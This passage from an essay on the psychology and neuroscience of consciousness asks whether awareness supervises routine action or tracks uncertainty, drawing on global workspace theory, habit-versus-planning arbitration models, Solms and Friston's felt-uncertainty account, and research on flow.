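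In the 1990s the neuropsychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed that a system around the hippocampus continually predicts what a person will perceive next and compares the prediction with the actual sensory input. In Gray's theory, people are conscious of the output of this comparison, including whether things are as expected. A mismatch interrupts the current action. Gray thought consciousness comes too late to guide fast movements, so its main use is to review what has just happened and help people do better next time.

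*Theories of Consciousness from the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View* (Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) also gives surprise a role in consciousness but does not equate the two. In its model, people are conscious of the few things in the focus of attention at any moment. Something can enter that focus involuntarily, through surprise, as a slamming door does when it departs from the brain's model of the surroundings. It can also enter voluntarily, through supervision, as a lecture does when a student decides to listen. The paper associates the involuntary route with the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, the voluntary route with the frontal lobes, and the focus itself with a region of the parietal lobes.

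Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for work on how the brain responds to threats, has a similar view of interruption. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* (Lundh, 2026), a review of LeDoux's 2023 book of the same name, discusses his example of a conversation. People can chat without consciously planning their words, because non-conscious mental models supply them. If the topic changes suddenly or they disagree, they probably have to think consciously about where to take the conversation.

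Lundh objects that people are conscious the whole time they are awake, so an unexpected event only gives their consciousness a new focus rather than switching it on. This fits the commuter, who was already conscious of his dinner plans when the lorry pulled out. The objection does not rule out the more modest claim that people become conscious *of a routine* when it fails.

Lundh also raises the possibility that people need consciousness earlier, when they build their mental models. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that learning new combinations of stimuli requires consciousness, while recalling them later often does not. If so, people need consciousness to acquire many of their routines, as well as to respond when a routine breaks down.

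### Broadcasting to the whole brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars published his global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or applying grammar, that work in parallel without consciousness. Pieces of information compete to reach all of these processes, and at any moment the person is conscious of the one that succeeds. Baars compares consciousness to a fire alarm because it makes the same information available to every process.

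Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, use a fire alarm to explain why broadcasting would be useful. The alarm has to reach everyone because nobody can know in advance who will need to respond, and each person interprets it according to local conditions. If the brain always needed the same specialist for the same event, a direct connection would be enough. Broadcasting is useful when the situation is ambiguous or unpredictable.

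Broadcasting also has a drawback, since two broadcasts at once would interfere with each other. Baars and colleagues estimate that each one lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds and holds one to four unrelated items. They also expect a message to lose its effect as it becomes familiar, which would help explain why people stop noticing what they do every day.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have turned this idea into a theory about neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal cortex. In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a course of lectures at the Collège de France, Dehaene names James and Shallice among the theory's precursors. He also describes a 1998 simulation that reproduces the pattern James noticed. In it, a network performed a version of the Stroop test, in which people see the word "blue" printed in green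 and must name the colour of the print, although reading the word is easier.

The network had specialised processors for words, colours and naming, and a set of workspace neurons connected to them all. The workspace played little part in routine tasks. It became active while the network searched for a way to perform the harder task, and stayed active while performance took effort. Its activity faded as the task became routine, but returned after errors. The simulation shows that a mechanism without an inner observer can produce James's pattern, but it is not evidence that workspace activity is what people experience, because the researchers assumed that link.

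In Dehaene's theory, the workspace becomes active not only in emergencies but also spontaneously, passing through one pattern after another even when nothing is happening around the person. A commuter's workspace can therefore be full of dinner plans without his supervising any action.

Dehaene distinguishes making information globally available from monitoring oneself. When a driver notices that the low-fuel light is on, he can use the information for almost anything, such as changing his route, asking a passenger about petrol stations or reproaching himself for not filling up. The car's electronics also detected the low fuel, but could only turn on the light. Self-monitoring is a further ability, which includes knowing how sure one is or that one has made a mistake. The climber in flow fits this division well, because information about the hold in front of her is available for everything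 she needs to do, while she has few explicit thoughts about how she is doing.

### A conductor and a window

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach compares the brain to an orchestra with a conductor. Closer To Truth's *Bach's Cortical Conductor Theory* describes the conductor as a structure in the prefrontal cortex that learns, through reward, to regulate activity elsewhere in the brain. The conductor directs attention, resolves conflicts between other processes and keeps a record of what it has attended to, called a "protocol", which people use for reflection and learning. Bach thinks that without the conductor people would be "sleepwalkers", able to coordinate perception and movement but not to reflect.

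In this theory the conductor does the supervising, and consciousness is the most recent memory in the record. This distinguishes fairly clearly between a commuter who was unaware of a red light and one who only forgot it. Either the light never entered the record, or it entered and was later lost. But Bach holds that access to a memory of an experience is enough for having been conscious, whether or not the experience took place. Someone with a false record of a red light would then have experienced one, which many people will find hard to accept.

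The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella gives consciousness a much more modest role. In *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*, Morsella, Godwin and colleagues (2015) imagine an animal resting in a warm cave. It can see the way out but has no reason to leave until it smells smoke. It then goes out hesitantly, still drawn to the warmth. According to their passive frame theory, the animal needs consciousness so that the smell, the warmth and the sight of the opening can all influence a single choice.

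Graziano and Morsella (2020), in *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness*, give the example of someone who carries a hot dish and resists the urge to drop it. They compare consciousness to a car window, which the driver needs but which does not drive the car. The processes that choose the action are unconscious. Unlike the global workspace, the conscious field is used only for controlling the muscles that move the body. It does no reasoning and has no memory of its own.

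Graziano and Morsella cite anarchic hand syndrome, a neurological disorder in which a person's hand may undo a button or grab someone else's belongings. The movements are skilled but take no account of the circumstances. They infer that, without consciousness, actions lose their sensitivity to context. But the patients have brain damage, which may have destroyed whatever combines the information needed to fit actions to circumstances, and removed awareness of the urge to act as a side effect.

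Passive frame theory does fit the climber. The burning in her forearms makes her want to let go, but she holds on because of everything else she is aware of. She is highly conscious, as Morsella would expect when there is a conflict over what her muscles should do.

### Supervisor, informant or companion

Most of these theorists agree that people are especially conscious of what they are doing when a routine is not enough. They could mean that consciousness is the supervisor, that it supplies the supervisor with information, or that it only accompanies supervision.

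The table gives the nearest fit for each theory. Several theorists shift between claims.

| Theory | What consciousness does | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|
| James | Favours some nerve currents over others | It is the supervisor |
| Norman and Shallice | Left open; goes with deliberate control | It accompanies supervision |
| Mandler | Provides a place for choice and repair | It is the supervisor, or part of it |
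| Gray | Presents the results of comparing expected and actual events | It supplies information |
| Baars and colleagues, Dehaene | Makes information available throughout the brain | It supplies information |
| Bach | Gives access to a record of what the conductor attended to | It supplies information |
| Morsella and colleagues | Lets many influences bear on one action | It supplies information |
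| LeDoux | Allows deliberate thought when a non-conscious model fails | It is the supervisor, or part of it |

People often confuse the claim that consciousness supervises action with the claim that it informs a separate supervisor. Halligan and Oakley (2021), in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, cite a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter as an explicit case of giving consciousness an executive role. But in Schacter's model, consciousness combines the results of specialised processes and passes them to a separate executive system.

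If consciousness were the supervisor of routine processes, people could not exercise supervisory control without it. Yet unseen stop signals can make people hold back, as Moors reported, and other unseen signals can prepare them to switch tasks. Dehaene considers such effects minuscule and attributes them to brief activity in the prefrontal cortex. The participants are also conscious of the task and its instructions throughout, so these experiments don't show that people can supervise a whole task unconsciously.

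If consciousness supplies information, people should be able to use information they are not conscious of in prepared responses but not in flexible ones. Earl describes an experiment in which the researchers Hansen and Skavensky swung a hammer at brief flashes of light, having decided beforehand to hit any flash that appeared. They did not consciously see flashes that came during a rapid eye movement, but they hit those spots as quickly and accurately as when they saw the flashes. People with blindsight, who have lost conscious sight in part of their visual field, can respond to objects there when asked to guess, but they do not act on those objects of their own accord. Both results would be expected if people need consciousness to use information in ways they have not prepared for. The blindsight result is weaker evidence, because the brain damage may also have cut other connections needed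 for action.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that consciousness accompanies supervision without contributing to it, because it would appear in the same situations either way. Even a strong correlation between awareness and novelty, of the kind James described, leaves this possibility open.

Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, distinguishes two views of what consciousness is. Functionalists say that consciousness *is* a certain role, such as making information globally available. Others say that it is the biological process that performs this role in human beings. If the second view is right, something else might perform the same role without being conscious, and a complete account of the role would not tell us what consciousness is.

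### Who supervises the supervisor?

A theory that explains the commuter's good sense by putting a sensible supervisor in his head still has to explain the supervisor's good sense. The supervisor must notice that the old exit is wrong, know where the new office is and decide to intervene, and these are the abilities that needed explaining. If each supervisor needs another to guide it, the series never ends. Philosophers call this the homunculus problem, after the Latin for "little man".

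The psychologist Alan Allport mocked the idea of a "General-Purpose Limited Capacity Central Processor". Norman and Shallice accepted much of the criticism and tried to keep their supervisor small. It cannot select or carry out an action, and contention scheduling controls most actions without it. They pointed out that problem-solving computer programs already contained parts that plan and monitor, and that nobody thinks these programs have a little man inside them.

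This reduces the problem, but something still has to determine which schemas to favour, and when. Norman and Shallice say that an act of will also depends on a "mandated decision", a conscious knowledge that a certain end is to be attained, but they do not explain how the person arrives at it. Later theorists have tried to fill this gap with formal models in which the uncertainty of competing systems determines which one controls behaviour.

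A common reply is to break the supervisor into parts that are each too simple to count as a little man. *The Central Executive System* names three widely accepted functions: switching between tasks, keeping relevant information in mind, and inhibiting distractions and strong responses. Someone who adds 123,145 and 224,187 while walking past neon signs has to start the sum, remember the digit to carry and ignore the signs. Researchers can study each function with simple tests. Evidence from people with frontal damage also supports the division, because doing badly on one test of supervision is a poor guide to how they will do on another.

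Allport also argued that no single place in the brain does the supervising. *The Central Executive System* agrees, but argues that the system can exist without one exact location. Cooling the prefrontal cortex in cats makes other areas respond more strongly to sensory stimulation, as if a restraint had been removed. In monkeys, cooling it reduces activity in a region that processes visual information and makes them worse at remembering what they see. The prefrontal cortex evidently controls activity elsewhere, even if many other regions take part.

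The philosopher Daniel Dennett prefers to do without an executive. He attributes the flexibility of conscious thought to specialised processes having access to one another. Global workspace theory shares this advantage, since broadcasting a signal widely can recruit the relevant processes without first identifying them. But the theory may still need an executive to decide which information wins the competition for the workspace. Baars and Dehaene answer that the outcome depends on factors such as signal strength and attention, which is acceptable only if attention does not itself need an executive to direct it. Bach's answer is that the conductor is made of the same kind of learning mechanism as the processes it directs and acquires its skill through reward.

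The homunculus objection is most serious for the claim that consciousness is the supervisor, because that claim makes it tempting to stop explaining once we reach a conscious self who decides. The objection is much weaker against the claim that consciousness supplies information, because supplying information does not require making decisions.

### The view that consciousness has no executive role

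Halligan and Oakley deny that consciousness has any supervisory role. They argue that unconscious brain systems produce people's thoughts, decisions and actions, along with the feeling of being in charge of them. These systems also select some of their results for a continuous "personal narrative". People can pass its contents on to others, which benefits the group, but being aware of the narrative has no effect by itself.

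Part of their case is that people know little about how they produce their own actions. The tongue may change shape 12 times a second during speech, and the speaker is aware of almost none of it. People can also feel that they are willing an action when they are not, as some amputees do with a missing limb. Others feel that they are not willing an action when they are, as in automatic writing or hypnosis. These cases show that the feeling of control is an unreliable guide to what controls an action. But few supervisory theorists claimed that consciousness controls details like tongue movements, which Norman and Shallice left to schemas.

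Earl, who also denies that consciousness is an executive, cites experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. People moved a finger whenever they liked and reported when they had first felt the intention to move. A brain signal that precedes movement began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention. Later researchers found that a more specific signal began closer to the intention, and sometimes after it. Moving a finger for no reason is also a poor test of supervision, because it involves no danger, no difficulty and no habit to overcome. Norman and Shallice placed lifting an arm near the zero point on their scale of will.

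Halligan and Oakley argue more generally that every psychological event has a prior cause in the brain, which leaves consciousness with nothing to do. They compare it to digestion, which does not exist apart from the workings of the gut. But digestion breaks down food, and it does so because it is something the gut does. If consciousness is likewise something the brain does, it can have effects in the same way. Their argument succeeds against the idea of a consciousness that intervenes in the brain from outside, but it does not show that the brain processes involved in being conscious of a lorry make no difference to whether the commuter brakes.

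## Whether uncertainty is what brings consciousness in

Norman and Shallice's theory leaves a gap about when the supervisor should intervene, and uncertainty may fill it. A brain could leave an action to routine while the routine's predictions are reliable and switch to a more flexible process when they are not. Some theorists add that consciousness comes in at that point. This claim is the most precise version of step 5 of the argument, and whether it is right depends partly on what they mean by uncertainty.

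### Several ways of not knowing

Information theory measures outcome uncertainty (about how things will turn out) and action uncertainty (about what to do next) on the same scale. If p is the probability of each possibility, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A climber with an even chance of finishing her route has 1 bit of outcome uncertainty, the maximum for two possibilities. If she is 95 per cent sure which of two holds to reach for next, her action uncertainty is only 0.29 bits. By contrast, a diner who likes two dishes equally has 1 bit of uncertainty about what to order and almost none about whether she will enjoy her dinner.

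Dunovan and Verstynen (2016), in *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic*, discuss how the brain might register uncertainty about actions. One pathway through the basal ganglia promotes movements and another suppresses them. On their view, the two compete whenever a person is deciding whether to act, and the state of this competition reflects how uncertain the person is.

People can also be uncertain about the odds themselves. Someone betting on a fair coin doesn't know how it will land but knows the odds, while someone betting on a bent coin doesn't know the odds either. Economists often call the first case "risk" and only the second "uncertainty", and an influential model of habit includes the same distinction.

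### Two controllers and a rule for choosing between them

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan asked why a brain would have separate systems for habit and planning, and how it would choose between them when they disagree. Their example is a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray to collect a pellet.

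The planning controller works out the value of pressing the lever by going through the consequences. Pressing delivers a pellet, going to the tray lets the rat eat it, and the pellet is worth eating. If the rat has come to dislike the pellets, eating one has a lower value, so the rat presses less. The habit controller stores only a number for how good pressing the lever has been. That number does not represent the pellet, so it stays the same when the rat comes to dislike the pellets, and the rat keeps pressing.

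Each controller makes its own kind of error. Planning takes memory and time, and in the model each further step the rat looks ahead adds error. Habit needs almost no calculation, but it learns slowly. It updates the value of pressing the lever from the stored value of going to the tray, so new information about the food takes several trials to affect the value of pressing the lever. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain tracks how uncertain each controller is about the value of an action and relies on the less uncertain one. They measure uncertainty as variance, the spread of the values that are still plausible given what the controller has learned.

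Invented figures for the commuter show how control passes from one to the other. Let n be the number of journeys he has made to a new job:

habit variance = 4 ÷ n

planning variance = 0.5

The variance for planning is 0.5. After one journey the variance for habit is 4, so he plans his route. After eight journeys it is also 0.5, and after nine it is 0.44, so he relies on habit. If the council then reroutes the road, his old journeys are no longer a guide, so n goes back to 1 and he plans again.

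In the model, learning that an outcome has lost its value does not change the stored number until the rat performs the action and gets that outcome. This would explain why the commuter whose firm had moved across town could know the new address on Monday morning and still take the old exit.

The same figures reproduce the main findings on rats if we add two assumptions. The first is that each step of looking ahead adds 0.25 to the planning variance. The second is that the brain counts only the last ten trials, because the world may have changed since the earlier ones, so the habit variance never falls below 0.4. Pressing the lever is two steps from eating, so its planning variance is 0.5 and habit eventually takes over. Going to the tray is one step from eating, so its planning variance is 0.25 and planning keeps control however long the training lasts. If the rat can press a lever for one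 food or pull a chain for another, the ten trials might divide into five for each action. The habit variance is then 0.8, and planning keeps control of both.

Rats behave this way. After moderate training they press the lever less once they dislike the food, but after long training they keep pressing. Rats that have learned two actions for two foods still adjust after long training. Rats also seem to keep adjusting their visits to the food tray, although Daw and colleagues consider this evidence less persuasive.

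Brain damage can leave one controller to guide behavior alone. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, still adjust to a change in the food after training that would give other rats a habit. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

### Looking for the arbitrator in people

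Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty tested the idea on people in 2014. Participants in a scanner made two choices in a row to reach coins of different values. In some parts of the task a choice nearly always led to the same place, and in others it led to either of two places equally often, which made planning less reliable. The researchers also varied whether every colour of coin counted or only one.

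A computer model then estimated, on each trial, how reliable each controller's predictions had been. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, which applies the same model to obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes the calculation. The model uses errors in predicting which situation follows a choice to estimate the reliability of planning, and the size of errors in predicting reward, whether the reward was better or worse than expected, to estimate the reliability of habit.

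Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked both reliability estimates and the comparison between them. Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* describes these regions as the arbitrator between the two systems. Their connections with regions that store habit values changed when planning controlled behavior. Lee and colleagues took this to suggest that the arbitrator works by restraining habit. Norman and Shallice's supervisor also influences routines without carrying out actions itself.

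A study that disrupted brain activity supports a causal role for the prefrontal cortex, though in a neighbouring region. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people rely more on habit-like choices. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity.

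It is less clear that the two controllers are separate systems. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, expected signals in the ventral striatum to reflect only habit-like predictions, but found that they mixed both kinds, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. Other researchers have since doubted whether people use the habit-like system in this task. Weilun Ding, in a doctoral thesis at Caltech, responds that a large sample showed signals of both kinds of prediction. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, found that the complexity of the task, as well as uncertainty, influences which controller is used.

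Neither the 2005 model nor the 2014 brain test refers to consciousness. A simple program could compare two variances, and the people in the scanner were awake and aware of their choices whichever controller was guiding them. Using this work to explain consciousness requires the added assumption that planning is conscious and habit is not. That assumption is odd given the rat experiments, because it would imply that a well-trained rat presses the lever unconsciously and then becomes conscious for the short walk to the tray.

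The model also gives control to whichever controller is less uncertain, so high uncertainty alone does not bring in planning. When the commuter is in an unfamiliar city, both controllers' estimates have large variances, and planning takes control only because it makes better use of the little he has learned. On this reading, consciousness would go with the less uncertain controller.

### Consciousness as felt uncertainty

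Solms, a neuropsychologist, and Friston do connect uncertainty with consciousness. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (2018), they argue that the most basic form of consciousness is feeling, such as hunger, fear or pain, and that sights and thoughts become conscious only when feeling extends to them.

Solms and Friston begin with the body's needs. A person has to keep their temperature, oxygen and water within narrow limits. Reflexes correct most departures from these limits, as when people sweat in the heat, but sweating can cool the body only so far. Beyond that the person has to do something, such as finding shade, and what will work depends on the circumstances. Solms and Friston propose that feelings guide the person's choice of action, and that people feel worse as they become less certain of meeting a need and better as they become more certain.

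A person can reduce prediction error by changing the prediction, changing the world, or changing how much precision to give each signal. Solms and Friston identify consciousness with adjusting precision. Since precision represents how certain the brain is, they describe consciousness as felt uncertainty.

Solms (2021), in *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, gives the example of someone trying to escape from a burning building through a room full of carbon dioxide. The brain normally regulates breathing without the person noticing. But this person has never been in a burning building, so they can't rely on what they have learned to decide which way to turn. As they move, the feeling of suffocation grows or fades, and they use these changes to guide themselves towards breathable air.

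A robot with an oxygen sensor could find its way out by the same method, turning round whenever the reading fell. Solms replies that an animal has many needs, and their importance changes with the situation. Fear at 5 out of 10 and sleepiness at 9 out of 10 do not add up to a total need of 14 out of 20 that a nap would reduce. The brain has to keep the needs apart and decide which comes first, and Solms thinks this is why fear and sleepiness feel different. This is a good reason to keep separate records of different needs, but a program can do that too, so it does not explain why the records should feel like anything.

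Solms and Friston accept much of this. They concede that a non-conscious mechanism could have handled uncertainty instead, and compare feeling to legs, which are one way of getting around but not the only one. They claim that feeling does this job in animals like us. That is harder to test than the claim that nothing else could do it, because a case of uncertainty handled without consciousness would not refute their claim.

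Solms and Friston think learning aims to make reliable predictions automatic, and that consciousness lasts until the problem is solved. The commuter would be conscious of each junction in his first week and lose that awareness as his predictions became reliable. Solms (2019) compares habit with sleep in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, since in both the brain may give incoming signals so little precision that they have no effect.

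### The brainstem evidence and the objections

Solms draws most of the evidence from the upper brainstem, at the base of the brain. Damage to two cubic millimetres there can abolish consciousness, while people can lose large parts of the cortex and stay conscious. When surgeons stimulated the area electrically in psychiatrically healthy patients, some reported sudden, intense feelings, including suicidal depression. Brain scans of people feeling strong fear, sadness, anger or joy show high activity in the upper brainstem and reduced activity in the cortex.

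Solms also cites children born with almost no cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with five such children and their families. The children smiled, laughed, fussed and arched their backs in response to what was happening, and preferred some toys and tunes to others. Rats without a cortex still groom, play, swim and mate, and the females can raise pups. Adults who have lost the insula or the prefrontal lobes, where other theorists locate feeling, still report feelings and often become more emotional.

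This is good evidence that feelings do not depend on the whole cortex. It is weaker evidence that the brainstem produces them, because the brainstem may only make them possible, as a power supply does for a lamp's light. The neuroscientist Christof Koch regards the brainstem nuclei as "enablers" of consciousness that do not supply its content. The stimulation results count against Koch, but the patients had a cortex, which may have contributed to what they felt. The children cannot describe their experience, so inferring feeling from their laughter depends on how strongly one thinks such behaviour indicates consciousness.

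Even if Solms is right that feeling arises in the brainstem, it does not follow that feeling measures uncertainty. A theory that the brainstem simply registers bodily damage and benefit would predict the same effects of lesions and electrical stimulation.

A referee of the 2018 paper objected that it explains consciousness by its function, the kind of explanation that philosophers designed the "hard problem" of consciousness to defeat. One can describe everything vision does and still ask why seeing feels like something. Solms replies that this question makes sense for vision but not for feeling, because nobody can have a feeling without feeling it.

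The psychologists Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge have evidence against that reply. In a study published in 2005, they showed thirsty people happy or angry faces too briefly to notice. People poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces than after the angry ones, although they reported no change in how they felt. A state with many of the effects of a feeling had changed what they wanted. Solms could say that this state was not a feeling because nobody felt it. But that would make unfelt feelings impossible by definition, and we would still need to know why some such states are felt.

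Another difficulty is that if consciousness is a response to uncertainty, a creature whose needs were all met and whose predictions were all correct should not be conscious. Solms answers that no living creature reaches this state, because its body and surroundings always change. This is true, but it also protects the theory from counterexamples, since every conscious moment will contain some uncertainty. The theory would be more informative if it predicted how much conscious experience a given amount of uncertainty should bring.

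Solms and Friston come close to such a prediction when they write that awareness of the outside world should fade in monotonous surroundings. They cite a 1953 experiment in which an image held perfectly still on the eye disappeared from view. But the viewers remained conscious while the image was gone, as did the drivers on Baldwin and colleagues' monotonous road. Cells in the eye respond less to a constant signal, which could explain the fading without a general theory of consciousness.

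### Situations without precedent

Two recent papers connect consciousness with novelty more loosely. In *Condensed Past, Thick Present*, Sverdlik (2026) says one of the main functions of consciousness is to judge situations that have no precedent or ready-made solution. People have to make a definite choice in such situations, since nobody can turn left and right at once. Sverdlik also says that people engage consciousness only when forced to, and do almost everything else without thinking.

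Sverdlik then extends the idea beyond brains by combining Friston's work with that of the physicist Lee Smolin. Smolin describes physical events as transitions from uncertainty to certainty, and suggests that the rare, unprecedented ones are the physical counterparts of conscious perceptions. Sverdlik treats consciousness as a late product of a process found throughout nature. If so, resolving uncertainty is too common to distinguish a commuter who is aware of the road from one who is not. Sverdlik also sets aside the differences between forms of consciousness, which are needed to describe a climber who is aware of the rock but not of herself.

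Dere, whose account of driving on routine began the case for a supervisory consciousness, proposes a way to detect conscious thought from the outside. When people learn by trial and error, their performance usually improves gradually, but sometimes it jumps because they have suddenly understood the problem. Dere would treat the jump as a time stamp and look for the brain activity of conscious thought just before it. The method would also work in animals that cannot describe what they are thinking.

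The proposal assumes that the mental work behind an insight is conscious. But many people describe answers that arrive in the shower, while they are thinking of nothing in particular. They are conscious of the answer, though they may not have been conscious of the work that produced it. Before using jumps in performance as a marker of consciousness, researchers would have to compare them with what people report thinking in the seconds before each jump.

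Sverdlik and Dere also differ from Solms on where in the brain consciousness operates. Sverdlik assigns the resolution of uncertainty to the cortex and routine to the structures beneath it, and Dere emphasises working memory and the prefrontal cortex. For Solms, the basic form of consciousness arises in the brainstem, and the cortex helps to keep it stable while a person thinks. So although all three connect consciousness with uncertainty, they disagree about what consciousness is.

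### Evidence that awareness follows uncertainty

Practice lowers activity in frontal regions, as a supervisory theory would predict. In 1994 the neurologist Marcus Raichle and colleagues scanned people who saw nouns and had to say a suitable verb for each, such as "hit" for "hammer". After less than 15 minutes of practice with the same list, activity fell in the left prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. It rose again when they were given a new list. But the speakers were presumably as conscious of the words on the tenth reading as on the first. They had stopped searching for a verb, as Logan's theory of automatization predicts. The scans therefore support a link between uncertainty and control, but they support a link between uncertainty and consciousness only if we already assume that control and consciousness are the same thing.

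Surprising events can also take over awareness. Christopher Asplund, René Marois and colleagues reported in 2010 that people looking for a target letter in a rapid stream of letters often missed it if an unexpected face had appeared shortly before. The effect wore off after a few faces, once they were no longer surprising. The commuter might similarly not notice the radio just after a deer runs across the road.

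Surprise does not guarantee awareness, however. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted the passes between basketball players while someone in a gorilla suit unexpectedly walked through the game, and about half did not notice. One could reply that the gorilla didn't surprise those viewers because their brains had not processed it far enough, but then surprise depends on attention and cannot be what first brings an event to awareness.

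Some learning seems to require awareness. In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When there was a silent gap of up to a second between the tone and the puff, only those who had noticed the connection learned. This fits the idea that people need consciousness to learn a prediction but not to use it afterwards.

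David Shanks and Peter Lovibond argued in 2002 that awareness goes with learning in both versions of the experiment, so the contrast between them may be less sharp than it looked. Even if the contrast holds, the need for awareness may come from memory rather than uncertainty. People have to remember the tone through the silent gap until the puff arrives, and the gap does not obviously make the puff more uncertain.

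### Conflicts that people do not see

If people needed consciousness to handle uncertainty, they would be unable to adjust their behaviour to a difficulty they had not noticed. Researchers test this with conflicts involving hidden signals. In *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation*, Desender, Van Lierde and Van den Bussche (2013) had 56 students press one key when they saw the number 1 and another when they saw 9. Before each number, the screen showed another 1 or 9, or a neutral X, for 33 milliseconds. In the first half of the experiment, symbols covered this first character so that people would not notice it.

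People respond more slowly when the hidden number conflicts with the visible one, because the hidden number leads them to prepare the wrong key. After a trial with a visible conflict, people usually guard against the distraction, so a second conflict slows them less. This adjustment, called conflict adaptation, is what matters for the question about control.

The students made the same adjustment when the conflict was hidden, but it was smaller than when they could see the conflict. A hidden conflict slowed them by 20 milliseconds after a trial in which the two numbers agreed, and by 8 milliseconds after a trial with a hidden conflict. When they could see the earlier number, the delays were 109 and 83 milliseconds.

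Studies disagree on whether people adapt to conflict they cannot see. Wilfried Kunde found no such adaptation. Simon van Gaal and colleagues did find it after shortening the pause between trials and removing a warning tone, in case the delay had let a weak trace fade. A later study again found none. Desender and colleagues suspect that asking people after every trial whether they had seen the hidden number erased the trace. Their own result is not solid either, because the adaptation to hidden conflicts was statistically reliable when they compared only trials where the numbers agreed or conflicted, but not when they included the neutral trials.

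In a 2014 follow-up, Desender and two colleagues again hid the conflicting signals but asked people after each trial whether responding had felt difficult. People adapted only after trials that had felt difficult. They had not seen the conflict, but they had apparently felt some hesitation. This brings the effect closer to Solms's theory than to a theory of unconscious control, because adaptation depended on a feeling of uncertainty, even though the cause of that feeling was hidden.

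Van Gaal and colleagues scanned people during a task in which unseen stop signals can make them hold back a response, and found that these signals activated parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in stopping. Activity in a control region is therefore not a sign that someone is conscious of what caused it.

### Being conscious of what one expects

People often become aware of expected things more readily than unexpected ones, although a theory that ties consciousness to surprise suggests the opposite. In 2011 Lucia Melloni and colleagues showed people letters hidden in visual noise. People who knew from earlier displays which letter to expect could see it through heavier noise, and the electrical brain responses that distinguished seen from unseen letters appeared at about 200 milliseconds instead of 300. In 2015 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that pictures of faces or houses also reached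 awareness faster when people expected them.

Predictive theories can accommodate this, since a good prediction helps the brain interpret a faint signal. But if so, being able to predict something sometimes makes people conscious of it, so the simple rule that consciousness becomes involved when prediction fails cannot be right.

People are conscious of much that is neither surprising nor difficult. A person sitting on a familiar beach is conscious of the sea, the warmth and the sound of the waves without any problem to solve. Nani, Manuello and colleagues (2019), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention*, conclude that people seem to need consciousness for unexpected situations and new tasks. They also review experiments in which people reported the gist of a natural scene, or whether a face was male or female, while busy with another task.

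Defenders of the uncertainty theory could say that the waves are never quite the same. But the person would probably be more uncertain while looking for lost car keys, and it is far from obvious that they would be more conscious then, since they would be more alert but conscious of fewer things.

### Flow as the hard case

Flow tests the theory because it combines high outcome uncertainty with low action uncertainty. Researchers design tasks to have this combination. The arithmetic task at Ulm, for example, adjusted its difficulty until people got about half the sums right, so each sum had about 1 bit of outcome uncertainty. This uncertainty falls slowly as the success rate moves away from 50 per cent. At 70 per cent it is still 0.88 bits, which may be why people can find a task absorbing without failing half the time.

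Outcome uncertainty alone cannot be what produces flow, because a coin toss has a full bit of it. In 2022 the psychologist David Melnikoff and colleagues proposed that flow depends on how much information people's actions carry about whether they will get what they want. They measure it as mutual information:

I(M; E) = H(E) − H(E | M)

M is what the player does, such as hitting or missing a target, and E is the result, such as winning or losing a point. H(E) is the uncertainty about the result before the player acts, and H(E | M) is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

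If a hit always wins the point and a miss always loses it, nothing is uncertain after the action, and I equals H(E), which is 1 bit at even odds and 0.47 bits for a player who wins 90 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the player hits half the time, but a hit wins the point only 80 per cent of the time and a miss wins it 20 per cent of the time. The odds of winning are still even, but 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain after the action, so I is only 0.28 bits, and for a coin toss it is zero.

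In five experiments with simple games and other activities, Melnikoff and colleagues found that people reported more flow when their actions carried more information about the result. This helps to explain why a match between challenge and skill is only loosely connected with flow. When there are only two possible results, a match produces the most information. More possible results allow for more information, so a bowler who might knock down any number of pins from none to ten could get up to 3.46 bits from each ball. The theory is meant to explain what causes flow, not consciousness.

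A climber on a hard route meets their description, because her own moves largely decide whether she reaches the top. She may have little uncertainty in the strict sense used by Daw and colleagues, because an experienced climber can know fairly exactly that she falls off such routes half the time. Their model also gives a reason her climbing would not become a habit. Planning a single move ahead adds little error, and the habit system has few past trials to learn from on a new route, so the planning controller could keep control even after decades of practice.

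If consciousness tracked action uncertainty, the climber should have very little consciousness, so the theory would fail on the same case as James's link between consciousness and hesitation. The theory does better if consciousness tracks outcome uncertainty, because it then predicts that the climber will be highly conscious and the commuter less conscious of the road. But the commuter is not less conscious overall, and the outcome of the dinner he is thinking about may not be in doubt.

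The table sets out the four combinations. The last column gives what people in each situation would probably say was on their minds.

| Situation | Outcome uncertainty | Action uncertainty | Mostly conscious of |
|---|---|---|---|
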